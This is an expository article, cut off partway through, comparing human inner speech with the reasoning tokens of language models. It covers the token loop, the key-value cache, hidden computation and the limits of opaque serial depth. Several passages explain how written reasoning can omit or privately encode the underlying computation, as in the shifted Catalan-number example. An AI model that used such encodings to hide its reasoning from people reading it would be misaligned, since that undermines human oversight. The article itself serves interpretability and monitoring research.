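# How human inner speech differs from the reasoning tokens of language models

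## What inner speech and reasoning tokens are

Inner speech is silent speech to oneself, which people experience as words in the head. Reasoning tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model writes before it gives its final answer. Researchers often call the full sequence a chain of thought. Psychologists have studied inner speech since the 1930s. Models that reason in writing became common in the 2020s, and their developers soon began to compare that writing to the voice in a person's head.

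Suppose someone without paper has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The person might silently say "twenty-five, one forty-four, that's one sixty-nine, so thirteen", repeat "thirteen" while adding the other two sides, and get thirty. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical response to the same problem from a model told to think step by step. The model writes that the perimeter is the sum of the sides, states that the longest side is missing, and uses the Pythagorean theorem to find it. It computes 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13 cm, and adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30 cm.

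The model uses full sentences where the person uses only number words, but otherwise the two solutions look much alike. Both split the problem into the same smaller problems, and both put the thirteen into words before using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Inner Speech* (2023) reports the philosopher Wade Munroe's argument that inner speech is an essential part of the reasoning in such cases. People doing mental arithmetic often recite a number they will need later, such as a digit to carry. On the theory of memory that Munroe uses, reciting preserves only the sound of the number word, so the person has to interpret the sound again before calculating with it. Something similar seems to hold for the model's "13", which is part of the text from which the model computes the last line.

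### Inner speech and how psychologists study it

Definitions of inner speech vary a little, and the differences matter when we apply them to a machine. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, a review of psychological research, define it as "the subjective experience of language in the absence of overt and audible articulation". The Stanford entry describes a mental phenomenon that occurs in, or represents, a natural language such as English and that the person can often notice by introspection. Mann and Gregory (2024), in *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, ask whether a chatbot might have inner speech, and they leave experience out of their definition. They define inner speech as internal representations with linguistic structure that an agent generates and can access. Reasoning tokens come close to meeting this definition, if one grants that the model is an agent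 and that text it writes for later use counts as internal. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's definition is harder to meet because it requires the model to experience something.

Inner speech is also only part of thinking, and it varies in how much it resembles speaking aloud. The encyclopedia entry *Inner Speech* (Fernyhough, 2026) describes a range from forms with tone, accent and pitch to abstract ones in which the sounds of words are faint or absent.

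Nobody can observe another person's inner speech directly, so psychologists study it indirectly. Some use questionnaires about how people talk to themselves, though Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech*, found that the answers of 51 students correlated significantly with their reports at random moments on only two of four scales. Others give people a beeper that sounds at random and have them report what they were experiencing just before the sound. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* describes a study of young adults in which inner speech occurred in 26% of these samples, ranging from 0 to 75% across individuals. Brain imaging and implanted electrodes record the activity that accompanies inner speech, and *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports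 real-time decoding of imagined sentences from the motor cortex of participants with such implants. Interference tasks keep the speech system busy, for instance by having people repeat "la" while they solve a puzzle. If this harms performance more than an equally demanding task without words does, inner speech was probably helping.

These methods all have known weaknesses. Long interviews about the sampled moments may change what people report, and volunteers who speak silently on request in a scanner may not be doing what they do at home. For interference tasks, *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 147 studies and found no common standard for what people repeat, how fast they repeat it, or whether they do so aloud or silently.

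The text of a model's reasoning is easy to study. A researcher with access to the reasoning tokens can read and count all of them, or change one and let the model continue from there, but a psychologist cannot do this with the sentences in someone's head.

### Tokens, layers and the loop

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in a standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that the model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. Words in other languages split into more tokens; for example, a twelve-word German title by Einstein becomes 27 tokens.

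The model contains a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers whose values come from training on text. The network performs its calculations in successive stages called layers. The model first turns each input token into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes new lists from these, and can draw on the lists for earlier tokens, so the numbers for "bank" can depend on whether "river" came before it. These lists inside the layers are the model's hidden states. They are not text, and users never see them. After the last layer, the model converts the result into scores for the possible next tokens. One complete run through the layers is a forward pass, which the engineering guide *transformers and attention* describes as applying "the model's operations to supplied inputs".

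A forward pass yields one new token. To produce a sentence the model has to go round a loop, which Jurafsky and Martin illustrate with the words "So long and thanks for". In their example the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The system draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Say it draws "all". That word joins the input, the model runs again on the longer text, and now "the" has a probability of 0.77. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as a formula:

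S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>)

Here S<sub>k</sub> is the sequence of tokens after k rounds, and S<sub>0</sub> is the user's question. M is the model, and ⊕ means adding the new token at the end. When the model in the triangle problem starts its last line, S<sub>k</sub> contains the question and every earlier line of working, including the 13.

The loop runs the same way for the reasoning and the answer. Levy and colleagues separate the two by purpose, since the answer is for someone to read and the reasoning tokens are for making the answer better. A model may produce reasoning tokens because the user asks for step-by-step work, the input contains worked examples, or training has made it a habit. Some training methods reward only the final answer, so the reasoning may take any form that helps. For this reason Levy and colleagues distinguish reasoning tokens from reasoning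 text, which is what a reader gets by reading the same tokens as English. The tokens can help produce the answer even where the English poorly describes how they do so.

According to OpenAI's developer documentation, which covers the company's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, a model can generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Developers can set the level of reasoning effort. They pay for the reasoning tokens as output but cannot read them.

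### Where the comparison comes from

Plato had Socrates define thought as the soul's talk with itself, and *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner's essay on language models, opens with that passage. The idea of inner speech comes more directly from the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, writing in 1934. Young children often talk aloud to themselves while they play or work at something difficult. Jean Piaget, who described the habit in the 1920s, saw it as a sign that children cannot yet adapt what they say to a listener. Vygotsky saw it as a stage between talking with others and silent inner speech. An adult first talks the child through a task, such as tying a shoe. The child then talks itself through such tasks aloud, later in a mutter, and finally in silence. Vygotsky also held that speech changes form and becomes abbreviated along the way, rejecting the behaviourist John B. Watson's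 view that it merely gets quieter.

Later research supports a good part of this. According to Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, children regularly talk to themselves between the ages of 3 and 8, most of all at around 5, and in some studies they do it more when a task is harder. Development is less uniform than in Vygotsky's outline, since many children go on talking to themselves aloud well into their school years and some adults never stop. The Stanford entry *Inner Speech* also cites forthcoming work in which the philosopher Daniel Gregory questions Vygotsky's evidence.

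Another line of psychological research began in 1974, when Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed that short-term memory for words depends on a "phonological loop". The loop has a store of sounds, which fade within a second or two, and a process of silent repetition that refreshes them. Inner speech here keeps words available for a little longer, a more modest role than in Vygotsky's account, where it lets people steer their own behaviour.

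Both ideas appear in the first paragraph of *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper that did much to spread the comparison after its formal publication in 2023. The paragraph describes a cook who reasons in words between actions ("I don't have salt, so let me use soy sauce and pepper instead"), and it cites Vygotsky on self-regulation and Baddeley on working memory. *ReAct* gives a language model two kinds of action. Some affect the outside world, such as a Wikipedia search. The others, which Yao and colleagues call thoughts, only add text to the model's input, where later steps can use it.

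The thoughts helped somewhat. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, the full method answered 27.4% of questions correctly on a test that requires combining Wikipedia articles, compared with 25.7% for a version without thoughts. On a fact-checking test, the full method scored 60.9% and the version without thoughts 58.9%. These results show that text in the input can improve what a model does next, but not whether it helps for the reasons that Vygotsky and Baddeley gave for people. The human tone of the thoughts doesn't show this either, because human annotators wrote the examples in the prompt by typing out their own thoughts as they worked. A model given such examples will tend to write like a person thinking aloud, whatever its layers are computing.

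A few months earlier, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, had named a robot planner after the inner voice. Their example is a person who tries a key in a locked door, notices that it doesn't fit and picks another. In the robot, a language model proposes each action, and other programs add sentences to its input about which objects are present and whether the action worked. In a simulated task of putting blocks into bowls of the same colour, the planner succeeded in 56% of runs when it received only a list of objects, and in 82% when it also received running updates on which goals it had reached. Much of this "monologue" therefore came from outside the language model, which makes it more like the adult's guidance in Vygotsky's account than the child's silent speech.

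Other papers borrowed the theory more explicitly. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (2022) proposes artificial agents that learn to generate for themselves the kind of guidance they once got from others. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) turns Vygotsky's idea into two functions. The first maps what an agent perceives to a representation of inner speech, and the second uses both the perception and that representation to choose an action. Buckner instead proposes using an entire language model as the inner speech of a larger system, which has separate modules for memory, perception and so on. His proposal is about how to build an agent, so it could succeed even if reasoning tokens are quite unlike inner speech.

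*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares chains of thought that the user can see to human thinking out loud, and hidden intermediate steps to inner speech. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise calls the hidden reasoning of recent models an inner monologue. The parallel is weaker than it looks because, for Vygotsky, speech became silent as part of a long development that changed the speech itself, whereas a company can hide a model's reasoning tokens without changing the loop that produces them.

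### When a human finding carries over

Similar wording in inner speech and reasoning tokens does not show that psychologists' findings about inner speech also hold for models. A finding carries over only if its cause in people is also present in the model.

People recall fewer words from a list when the words take longer to say. The phonological loop offers an explanation, because long words take longer to repeat and the stored sounds fade in the meantime. A language model has no store of sounds that fades within two seconds, and earlier tokens stay in its input as long as there is room for them. The human result therefore gives no reason to expect the same effect in a model. If a model did handle lists of long words worse, the cause would be different, perhaps that long words break into more tokens.

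The test also helps us avoid inferring too much from behaviour. Mann and Gregory gave text-davinci-003, a 2022 model that wrote no reasoning tokens, tasks that people would normally do by saying words silently. It answered correctly that "dog" rhymes with "log", but it also answered that the invented word "lorten" does not rhyme with "shorten", and gave the reason that one has the vowel "o" and the other has the vowel "o". In a person, the right answers would suggest silent pronunciation. Mann and Gregory concluded that statistical completion of text could explain everything the model wrote, right and wrong.

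Some findings about inner speech may well apply to reasoning tokens too. If writing down an intermediate result helps people because later steps can use it, writing "13" could help a model for the same reason. Which findings carry over depends largely on four differences between people and models. First, people's memories, goals and perceptions persist between inner sentences, whereas a model computes each new token from the sequence of tokens so far. Second, a person's wordless processing can continue alongside inner speech for as long as a problem takes, while a model has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token. Third, people can often solve a problem without inner speech, but a model can do without reasoning tokens only when the work fits into the forward passes that produce the answer. Fourth, inner speech can shrink to fragments that would mean little to anyone else,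 which raises the question of how far a model's reasoning text can shrink before its answers get worse.

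## What a model carries from one token to the next

When the model in the triangle problem writes "13", the forward pass that produced it is over. The next pass starts again at the first layer, with a token sequence that now includes the 13. *State over Tokens* (Levy and colleagues, December 2025) bases its account of reasoning tokens on this fact. It uses "state" as computer scientists do, to mean the information that captures where a process stands and helps determine what happens next. On this account, the tokens are the state of the model's reasoning, and nothing else persists from one pass to the next.

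Levy and colleagues' update rule, S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>), treats the model M as a pure function, one whose output depends only on its input. They count the seed of the random number generator as part of the input, because random sampling can otherwise continue the same text with "all" on one run and "the" on another. With the seed included, S<sub>k</sub> fixes everything the model can do at step k, and changing a token in S<sub>k</sub> starts a different process from that point on.

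### The whiteboard

Levy and colleagues illustrate the rule by imagining a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval, they can read the board, think, and add one word. Most people would write down intermediate results under these conditions, and they might well use private shorthand. An observer could read "CHECK" as an instruction to check the previous step when the writer meant it to mark where to resume.

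The words on the board correspond to the reasoning tokens, and the ten seconds to the fixed amount of computation a model can do for each token. Levy and colleagues use the story to criticise the term "scratchpad", another common name for reasoning tokens. People use a scratchpad to supplement their memory, which keeps working while they write, but the person in the room has only the board.

In a shorter web version of the paper, Levy and colleagues add an important step to each cycle. Before the clock starts, the person re-reads the board from the beginning and tries to predict each word, which reconstructs the mental work that led to that word.

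### Two ways to write the Catalan numbers

Levy and colleagues then replace the language model with a much simpler function. The Catalan numbers are a sequence that turns up in counting problems, such as how many ways there are to put brackets in a product. The first is C<sub>0</sub> = 1, and each later one comes from all those before it:

C<sub>n</sub> = C<sub>0</sub>C<sub>n−1</sub> + C<sub>1</sub>C<sub>n−2</sub> + … + C<sub>n−1</sub>C<sub>0</sub>

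Suppose M takes the list so far and appends the next number. Asked for the sixth Catalan number, it writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, and on the last call it computes 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. Every number on the list went into the 42, but few people would call the list an explanation of it, because the multiplications and additions are missing. A reader cannot work out from the list that M performed them, because another formula would produce the same numbers. That formula uses only the previous number and its position, and at this point in the sequence it amounts to multiplying 14 by 3.

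A second function computes two numbers on each call but writes down only the later one, so it needs three calls instead of six and writes 1, 5 and 42. (Levy and colleagues give the values as 1, 2, 5, which seems to be a slip.) It recomputes the missing numbers whenever it needs them. This shows that a computation can reach the right answer through a written sequence that omits some of the intermediate results, as well as the arithmetic between them. A correct answer is therefore not enough to establish that a model's reasoning text is complete.

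In the other version of the example, the function writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. On each call it subtracts ten from every number on the list, computes the next Catalan number, and adds ten before writing it down. At the end it subtracts ten from the last number and reports 42. An observer who knows the Catalan numbers would think every entry was wrong. If the observer corrected the 15 to a 5, the next call would subtract ten and calculate with −5. So tokens can contain exactly the information needed for the next step and still mean something different from what a reader thinks they mean.

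Both examples show that written reasoning can differ from the computation behind it, but not how often this happens in language models. A programmer could add the shift by ten in one line, but a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text in which "13" means thirteen, and it would need extra computation to write and read a private code. Levy and colleagues hypothesize that training on human language may incline models to use words in something like their ordinary senses. A later section covers experiments on how far real reasoning text departs from the underlying computation.

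### The key-value cache

The computers that run language models keep more than tokens between passes, which seems to contradict the claim that only tokens persist. In each layer, the model computes two kinds of lists of numbers, called keys and values, from every token's hidden state. When it processes a new token, it compares that token with the keys of earlier ones to determine how much of each value to take in. Researchers call this attention. Recomputing the keys and values for every new token would waste time, so developers store them in the key-value cache.

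The cache is much larger than the token sequence. For example, a small model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family has 28 layers, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, and each key or value is a list of 128 two-byte numbers. That makes 114,688 bytes, or 112 kilobytes, per token. At the maximum length listed in the file, 40,960 tokens, the cache would fill about 4.7 gigabytes, while the token sequence would fit into about 90 kilobytes. It therefore seems odd to say that only the token sequence carries anything forward.

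Levy and colleagues reply that the cache holds nothing beyond what the model would recompute from the tokens. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens with a cache, as is usual, and then 30 without one, reprocessing the entire sequence at every step. The models always chose the most probable token, so the output did not depend on chance. All 30 tokens matched in all six models, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. This result is expected from the models' design, since the keys and values follow by fixed calculations from the hidden states, which follow from the tokens, so the small size of the models matters little.

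Qasim and colleagues also tried a shortcut that rebuilds keys and values layer by layer from hidden states, and it failed badly with the Gemma 3 model. Accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, which is close to guessing. This doesn't count against the reply, because the fault was in the shortcut. Most of Gemma 3's layers attend only to a recent stretch of text, and the shortcut didn't keep track of positions as those layers require. When Qasim and colleagues reran the same model on the full token sequence, its 30 tokens matched, as the other models' tokens had.

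The reply depends on all the earlier tokens still being there. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. In their training data, the blocks average about 1,150 tokens and the summaries about 194. After each summary, the software removes the block, so later tokens can draw only on the summary. But it keeps the summary's cached values, which the model computed while it could still attend to the whole block. When they recomputed these values from the summaries without the blocks, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, fell by 15 percentage points. In such a system, the cache holds information that the remaining text does not, though all of it could be recomputed from the full original text.

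### Hidden work that later steps use

The cache adds no information in the technical sense, because the tokens already determine its contents, but it stores the results of work that the tokens do not display. Similarly, the number 8,633 determines its only pair of prime factors, 89 and 97. Writing the factors next to the number adds no information, but it saves work for anyone who needs them, and a person who sees only "8,633" may not realise that somebody has already found them.

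*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) shows how much can depend on such work. Li gave models a rule to cancel an order only if its status was pending, along with the order's status. After a model had processed the text, Li changed the status, for example from pending to shipped, and updated the cached values for the status word but not for any later token. Llama-3.1-8B still decided by the old status. When Li also recomputed the values for everything after the status word, the decision switched completely. In one of the other three model families, updating the status word alone recovered about 14% of the switch, and in the other two it recovered almost nothing.

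The models had evidently computed what to do with the order while processing the text after the status, and had stored the result there, much of it at punctuation marks and line breaks. Copying the cached values at the eight most influential positions recovered 74 to 79% of the decision, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random positions. Li then left the status alone and changed one word of the rule so that the correct action reversed. The cached values from the later tokens carried the whole reversed decision, so they held a conclusion that the prompt never states, not just a copy of the status word.

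The models in these experiments decided without writing out any reasoning. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning first, updating the status word was enough, because the model went back to the status while writing. Reasoning tokens may therefore make a model rely less on conclusions stored at earlier positions, at least in simple cases where the relevant fact is easy to find in the text.

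Other experiments use text with no content. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), models process a row of dots between a question and its answer. In one test, the researchers took 409 pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different value for the unknown y, and copied the cached values at 100 dots from the first problem into the second. The visible text stayed the same, but the first problem's answer rose hundreds of places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The swap usually spoiled the second problem's answer without fully replacing it with the first's, so the model did not rely on the dots alone. In problems with two numbers to add, the numbers were represented at different dots, and the researchers could alter each one separately.

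In all these cases, a full rerun from the tokens would rebuild the hidden work. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept directly into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's hidden states for earlier text, and then asked the model about it. The stored states then contained information that the tokens did not, but only because the researchers had added it, and a rerun would erase it. The model's written answers denied the insertion. But when the researchers converted hidden states from its intermediate layers into scores for possible next tokens, they found clear signs that the model had detected the concept, which weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how a model might introspect, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.2%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

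Levy and colleagues are right that, for an ordinary model with its full text in view, the tokens determine everything that carries over. But later steps use the results of earlier computation as well as the visible words, because the model either keeps those results in the cache or computes them again. The whiteboard analogy is misleading if it leaves out the re-reading, because it then suggests that all of each cycle's computation is lost except for one word.

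### Up through the layers and on to later tokens

Later steps can use hidden work from earlier positions, but a model still has reason to write things down because that work can move only in certain directions. The computation is like a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer, starting with the first layer at the bottom. Information moves up within a column. An article on Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on the inner workings of language models, describes how each layer reads from a running list of numbers and adds its result to the list, which then goes to the next layer. Information also moves right, from one column to another, because attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

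Attention in a given layer uses what the layers below it have computed. Suppose a 28-layer model processes "25 + 144 =" and computes the result, 169, in layer 20. Later tokens can use this result only in layers 21 to 28. If taking the square root needs ten layers, those eight are not enough, however many tokens follow.

If the model writes "169", the number enters the next columns at the bottom, and all 28 layers can work on it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that in a standard transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, writing a token is the only way to get information from later layers back to earlier ones. The paper concludes that a computation with enough steps, each needing the result of the one before, has to pass through written tokens. The next section covers how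 many steps fit between tokens and what changes in designs that feed hidden states back directly.

Li's experiments are consistent with this account. At the punctuation marks, the conclusion about the order became detectable roughly a third of the way up the layers. At the position that gave the answer, the decision was settled about three quarters of the way up. The conclusion had thus moved to a higher layer and a later token, and enough layers remained for the model to use it without writing it down.

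### How narrow the way back is

The path up and to the right is wide, since every layer can draw on the stored values of every earlier token. The way back to the first layer is one token at a time, and we can work out how much a token can carry at most. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, and every doubling of the number of options adds another bit. The Qwen3 model on Hugging Face has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so the ceiling for one token is

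log<sub>2</sub> 151,936 ≈ 17.2 bits.

The hidden state for one token in this model, at any one layer, consists of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each:

2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits.

Writing out every bit of one hidden state would take at least 1,904 tokens.

The result does not depend much on the details. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the Qwen3 vocabulary at 151,669 tokens, which also gives 17.2 bits, and *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) uses about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 150,000. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares about 15 bits per token with 40,960 bits for a larger hidden state, about 2,700 times as many, and presents this gap as a reason to let models reason in hidden states.

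Both numbers are upper limits, however, not measurements of what a model transmits. A token carries 17.2 bits only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, which almost never happens in reasoning text. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while working on AIME problems. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's probabilities were just before it chose each token. It was below 0.01 for about half of the tokens and above 0.672 for only a fifth. If the paper used natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.672 is just under one bit. The tokens with the highest entropy were often words like "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could turn in several directions, while those with the lowest completed words or mathematical expressions.

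The predictable half is still useful. Once the model has computed 25 + 144, it is nearly certain what to write next, so writing "169" adds almost no information as measured by entropy. Entropy counts only what a full run of the model could not predict from the earlier text. But writing the number makes it available to the first layer on the next pass, which can start from it instead of having to compute it.

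The ceiling for hidden states is just as loose. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, looked for single input vectors that would make a model reproduce a given passage. One of their models, Llama-3.2-1B, has input vectors that are lists of 2,048 numbers, the same length as the hidden state in the calculation above. With passages from books, the best vectors supplied about 2,120 bits on average, which is roughly 6% of the theoretical 32,768 but more than 120 times the ceiling for one token.

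Even the 2,120 bits probably overstate what a model could reason with. Kuratov and colleagues found each vector by a long search for that one passage, whereas a model has to compute its hidden states in a single pass. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such vectors are useful for anything besides reciting the text. Putting a vector before multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy, even with the original passage still in the input. When the model had to generate its answers, its performance collapsed almost entirely. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vectors steer the model into reproducing the text without giving it content it can use flexibly. The return path is narrow, but the factor of 1,900 compares storage sizes, and the difference in usable content could be far smaller.

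### An exact record and a fading voice

A token stays the same for as long as it remains in the model's input, so the "13" in the triangle problem is unchanged even ten thousand steps later. Inner speech is much less durable, since the sounds in Baddeley and Hitch's phonological loop soon fade without repetition. A person's memory of the words fades gradually, while the model's record ends at a fixed limit, such as the 40,960 tokens of the small Qwen3 model.

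The whiteboard analogy describes a language model's token loop well, but it fits ordinary human thinking poorly because people's memories and goals persist after the words are gone.

A model can fail to use a lasting record correctly. In another of Li's experiments, the text gave the order's correct status, but Li replaced the cached values at later positions with ones from the opposite conclusion. The models followed the false conclusion, even though the correct status was still in the text.

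Permanence is also a drawback when the record is wrong. A person who notices a mistake can stop repeating the wrong number, and its sound is gone within seconds. A model that has written "14" for the longest side of the triangle cannot delete it, because the update rule only adds tokens. The model can write a correction, but every later pass then starts from a text that contains both numbers.

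## How much a model can work out between tokens

A standard language model runs a fixed number of layers for each token, so a calculation too long for one forward pass has to continue from something the model has written. The longer the chain of calculations that fits into one pass, the more reasoning the model can do without writing it down.

### Counting the steps in a pass

Counting layers gives only a rough answer, because a layer contains several kinds of operation and the boundaries between layers are not always clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead use circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations called gates, each taking at most two numbers. Gates that do not depend on each other's results can work at the same time. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain in which each gate depends on the result of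 the one before.

To add eight numbers, four gates add them in pairs, two gates add the four results in pairs, and one gate adds the remaining two. That makes seven additions, but the longest chain has only three. Each round halves the number of values left, so adding n numbers takes log<sub>2</sub> n rounds, rounded up, or 20 rounds for a million numbers.

Neural networks consist largely of such sums. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. A unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, which takes two steps. A unit in the second layer multiplies four values by weights (one step), adds them up (two steps) and applies the function (one step). The output needs one step to multiply and two to add. The depth of the whole network is 2 +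 4 + 3 = 9.

Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The definition limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a table of every possible input and its answer would count as a very shallow circuit for almost any function. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is generally not feasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one circuit that computes the function and report its depth as an upper bound.

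Opaque serial depth is the circuit depth of the deepest calculation between points in the computation that people can read. In an ordinary language model, every token counts as readable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass, even if the model writes thousands of reasoning tokens.

The largest model for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this by hand is Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. Ten of the layers attend to the whole text. Each of these computes two sums over all T tokens, which adds 2 log<sub>2</sub> T steps to 165 others. The remaining 52 layers attend only to a recent stretch of text, so they take 185 steps each however long the text is. Turning tokens into numbers at the start and numbers into token scores at the end takes another 52 steps. In total:

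52 × 185 + 10 × (165 + 2 log<sub>2</sub> T) + 52 = 11,322 + 20 log<sub>2</sub> T

At the model's full context of 128,000 tokens, log<sub>2</sub> T is about 17, and the bound is 11,662 steps. Increasing the text from 1,000 tokens to 128,000 adds only about 140 steps, or just over 1%. The number of layers matters far more, since every layer adds a full set of steps.

A chain of 11,662 steps sounds like a lot of thinking, but each step is a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication, and a large share of them only add up long lists inside a layer. The total also depends on what counts as one gate. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow any function of two 32-bit values as a gate. Their rule of thumb for a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and a text of S tokens is

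L × (4 log<sub>2</sub> d + log<sub>2</sub> S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. For a model of Gemma's size this gives about 5,300, less than half of the other figure. Absolute depths from different methods are therefore not comparable. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers who keep their designs secret should report depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated in the same way.

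### What theorems say about written steps

Theorists have proved limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass by showing that a shallow circuit could do the same. The proofs assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and that the model's numbers have limited precision. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, depending on the exact assumptions, the circuit's depth either stays constant or grows only in proportion to log n for an input of length n.

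*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, a 2024 paper by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, compares what models can do with and without written steps. If every number in the model has a fixed number of bits, one pass can solve only problems in a class called AC<sup>0</sup>. This class excludes even the simple task of telling whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The theorem no longer rules out that task if the number of bits may grow slowly with the length of the input.

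Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T tokens before answering can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. This holds even with a fixed number of bits per number, provided the size of the hidden states can grow in proportion to log n, where n is the input length. Roughly, the model writes the output of one gate per token and uses attention to read earlier outputs when it computes later ones.

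Five cups stand in a row, and a model must work out their final order after a list of N shuffles. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use an abstract version of this puzzle in *T2MLR* to compare model designs. A model can solve it in a single pass by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, so that 16 shuffles become 8, then 4, then 2, then 1. This takes log<sub>2</sub> N layers, and Cai and colleagues know of no shallower method that transformers can learn. They also cite a proof that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log N. With the pairing method, a four-layer model can handle at most 16 shuffles in one pass, but a model that writes down the order of the cups after every shuffle can keep going until it runs out of room for text.

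Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems a computer can solve reasonably fast have no circuit of depth log n. One example is planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random.

The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't determine what a particular model can do with a particular prompt. For example, they don't rule out a 62-layer model tracking 16 shuffles in one pass. The positive result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

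### Twenty steps and five written numbers

Suppose the task is to apply a rule twenty times. If the current number is even, halve it. If it is odd, triple it and add one. Starting from 27, the results are:

82, 41, 124, **62**, 31, 94, 47, **142**, 71, 214, 107, **322**, 161, 484, 242, **121**, 364, 182, 91, **274**

Now suppose that a model can apply the rule four times in one pass, and that each number fits into one token. The first pass reaches 62 and runs out of layers. Hidden results can only move up through the layers and on to later tokens, so the next pass cannot start from 62 unless the model writes it. The model writes 62, then 142, 322 and 121, and finally the answer, 274. Only five of the twenty results appear in the text.

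In real models, the number of steps that fit into a pass varies with the kind of step, and a later section covers what models can do without reasoning tokens. A model might also have memorised the sequence that starts at 27, because 27 is a well-known starting point for this rule. The limit applies only where each step needs the result of the one before, so many calculations that seem to need twenty steps need fewer. Adding twenty numbers in pairs takes five rounds, and so does combining twenty shuffles of the cups.

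The limit also sets only a minimum for what the model has to write. The model can write all twenty numbers even though depth alone would not force it to, and it may well do so if it has learned from people's worked solutions.

### Many calculations at once

Opaque serial depth measures the length of a chain of sequential steps and does not count how many operations run in parallel. By a common rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two operations for every parameter, or adjustable number, in the model, which is roughly 54 billion operations for a model with 27 billion parameters. With a chain of at most 11,662 steps, such a model averages at least 4.6 million operations per step.

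In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of this parallel work inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model out of parts that are easier to interpret and used it to find which parts led to an answer. They then altered the corresponding hidden states in the real model to see whether its output changed as expected.

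Researchers found two main lines of calculation running in parallel when a language model added 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. People who add on paper usually start with the last digits and carry the one. That method has no step like the model's rough estimate, which did not appear in the model's written output.

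Lindsey and colleagues also had the model write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the model's hidden states already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible last words. The line normally ended in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the representation of that word, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So the model had chosen the last word several tokens in advance and written the line to lead to it.

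These findings are compatible with the depth limit, because choosing a rhyme takes few steps that depend on each other, and the model's upper layers can use that choice when processing later tokens. The findings also show that a model can do many computations in parallel within a few sequential steps. The text of a model's reasoning may include every result that had to return to the first layer but omit most of the computation, including plans that shape the wording.

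### Running the same layers again

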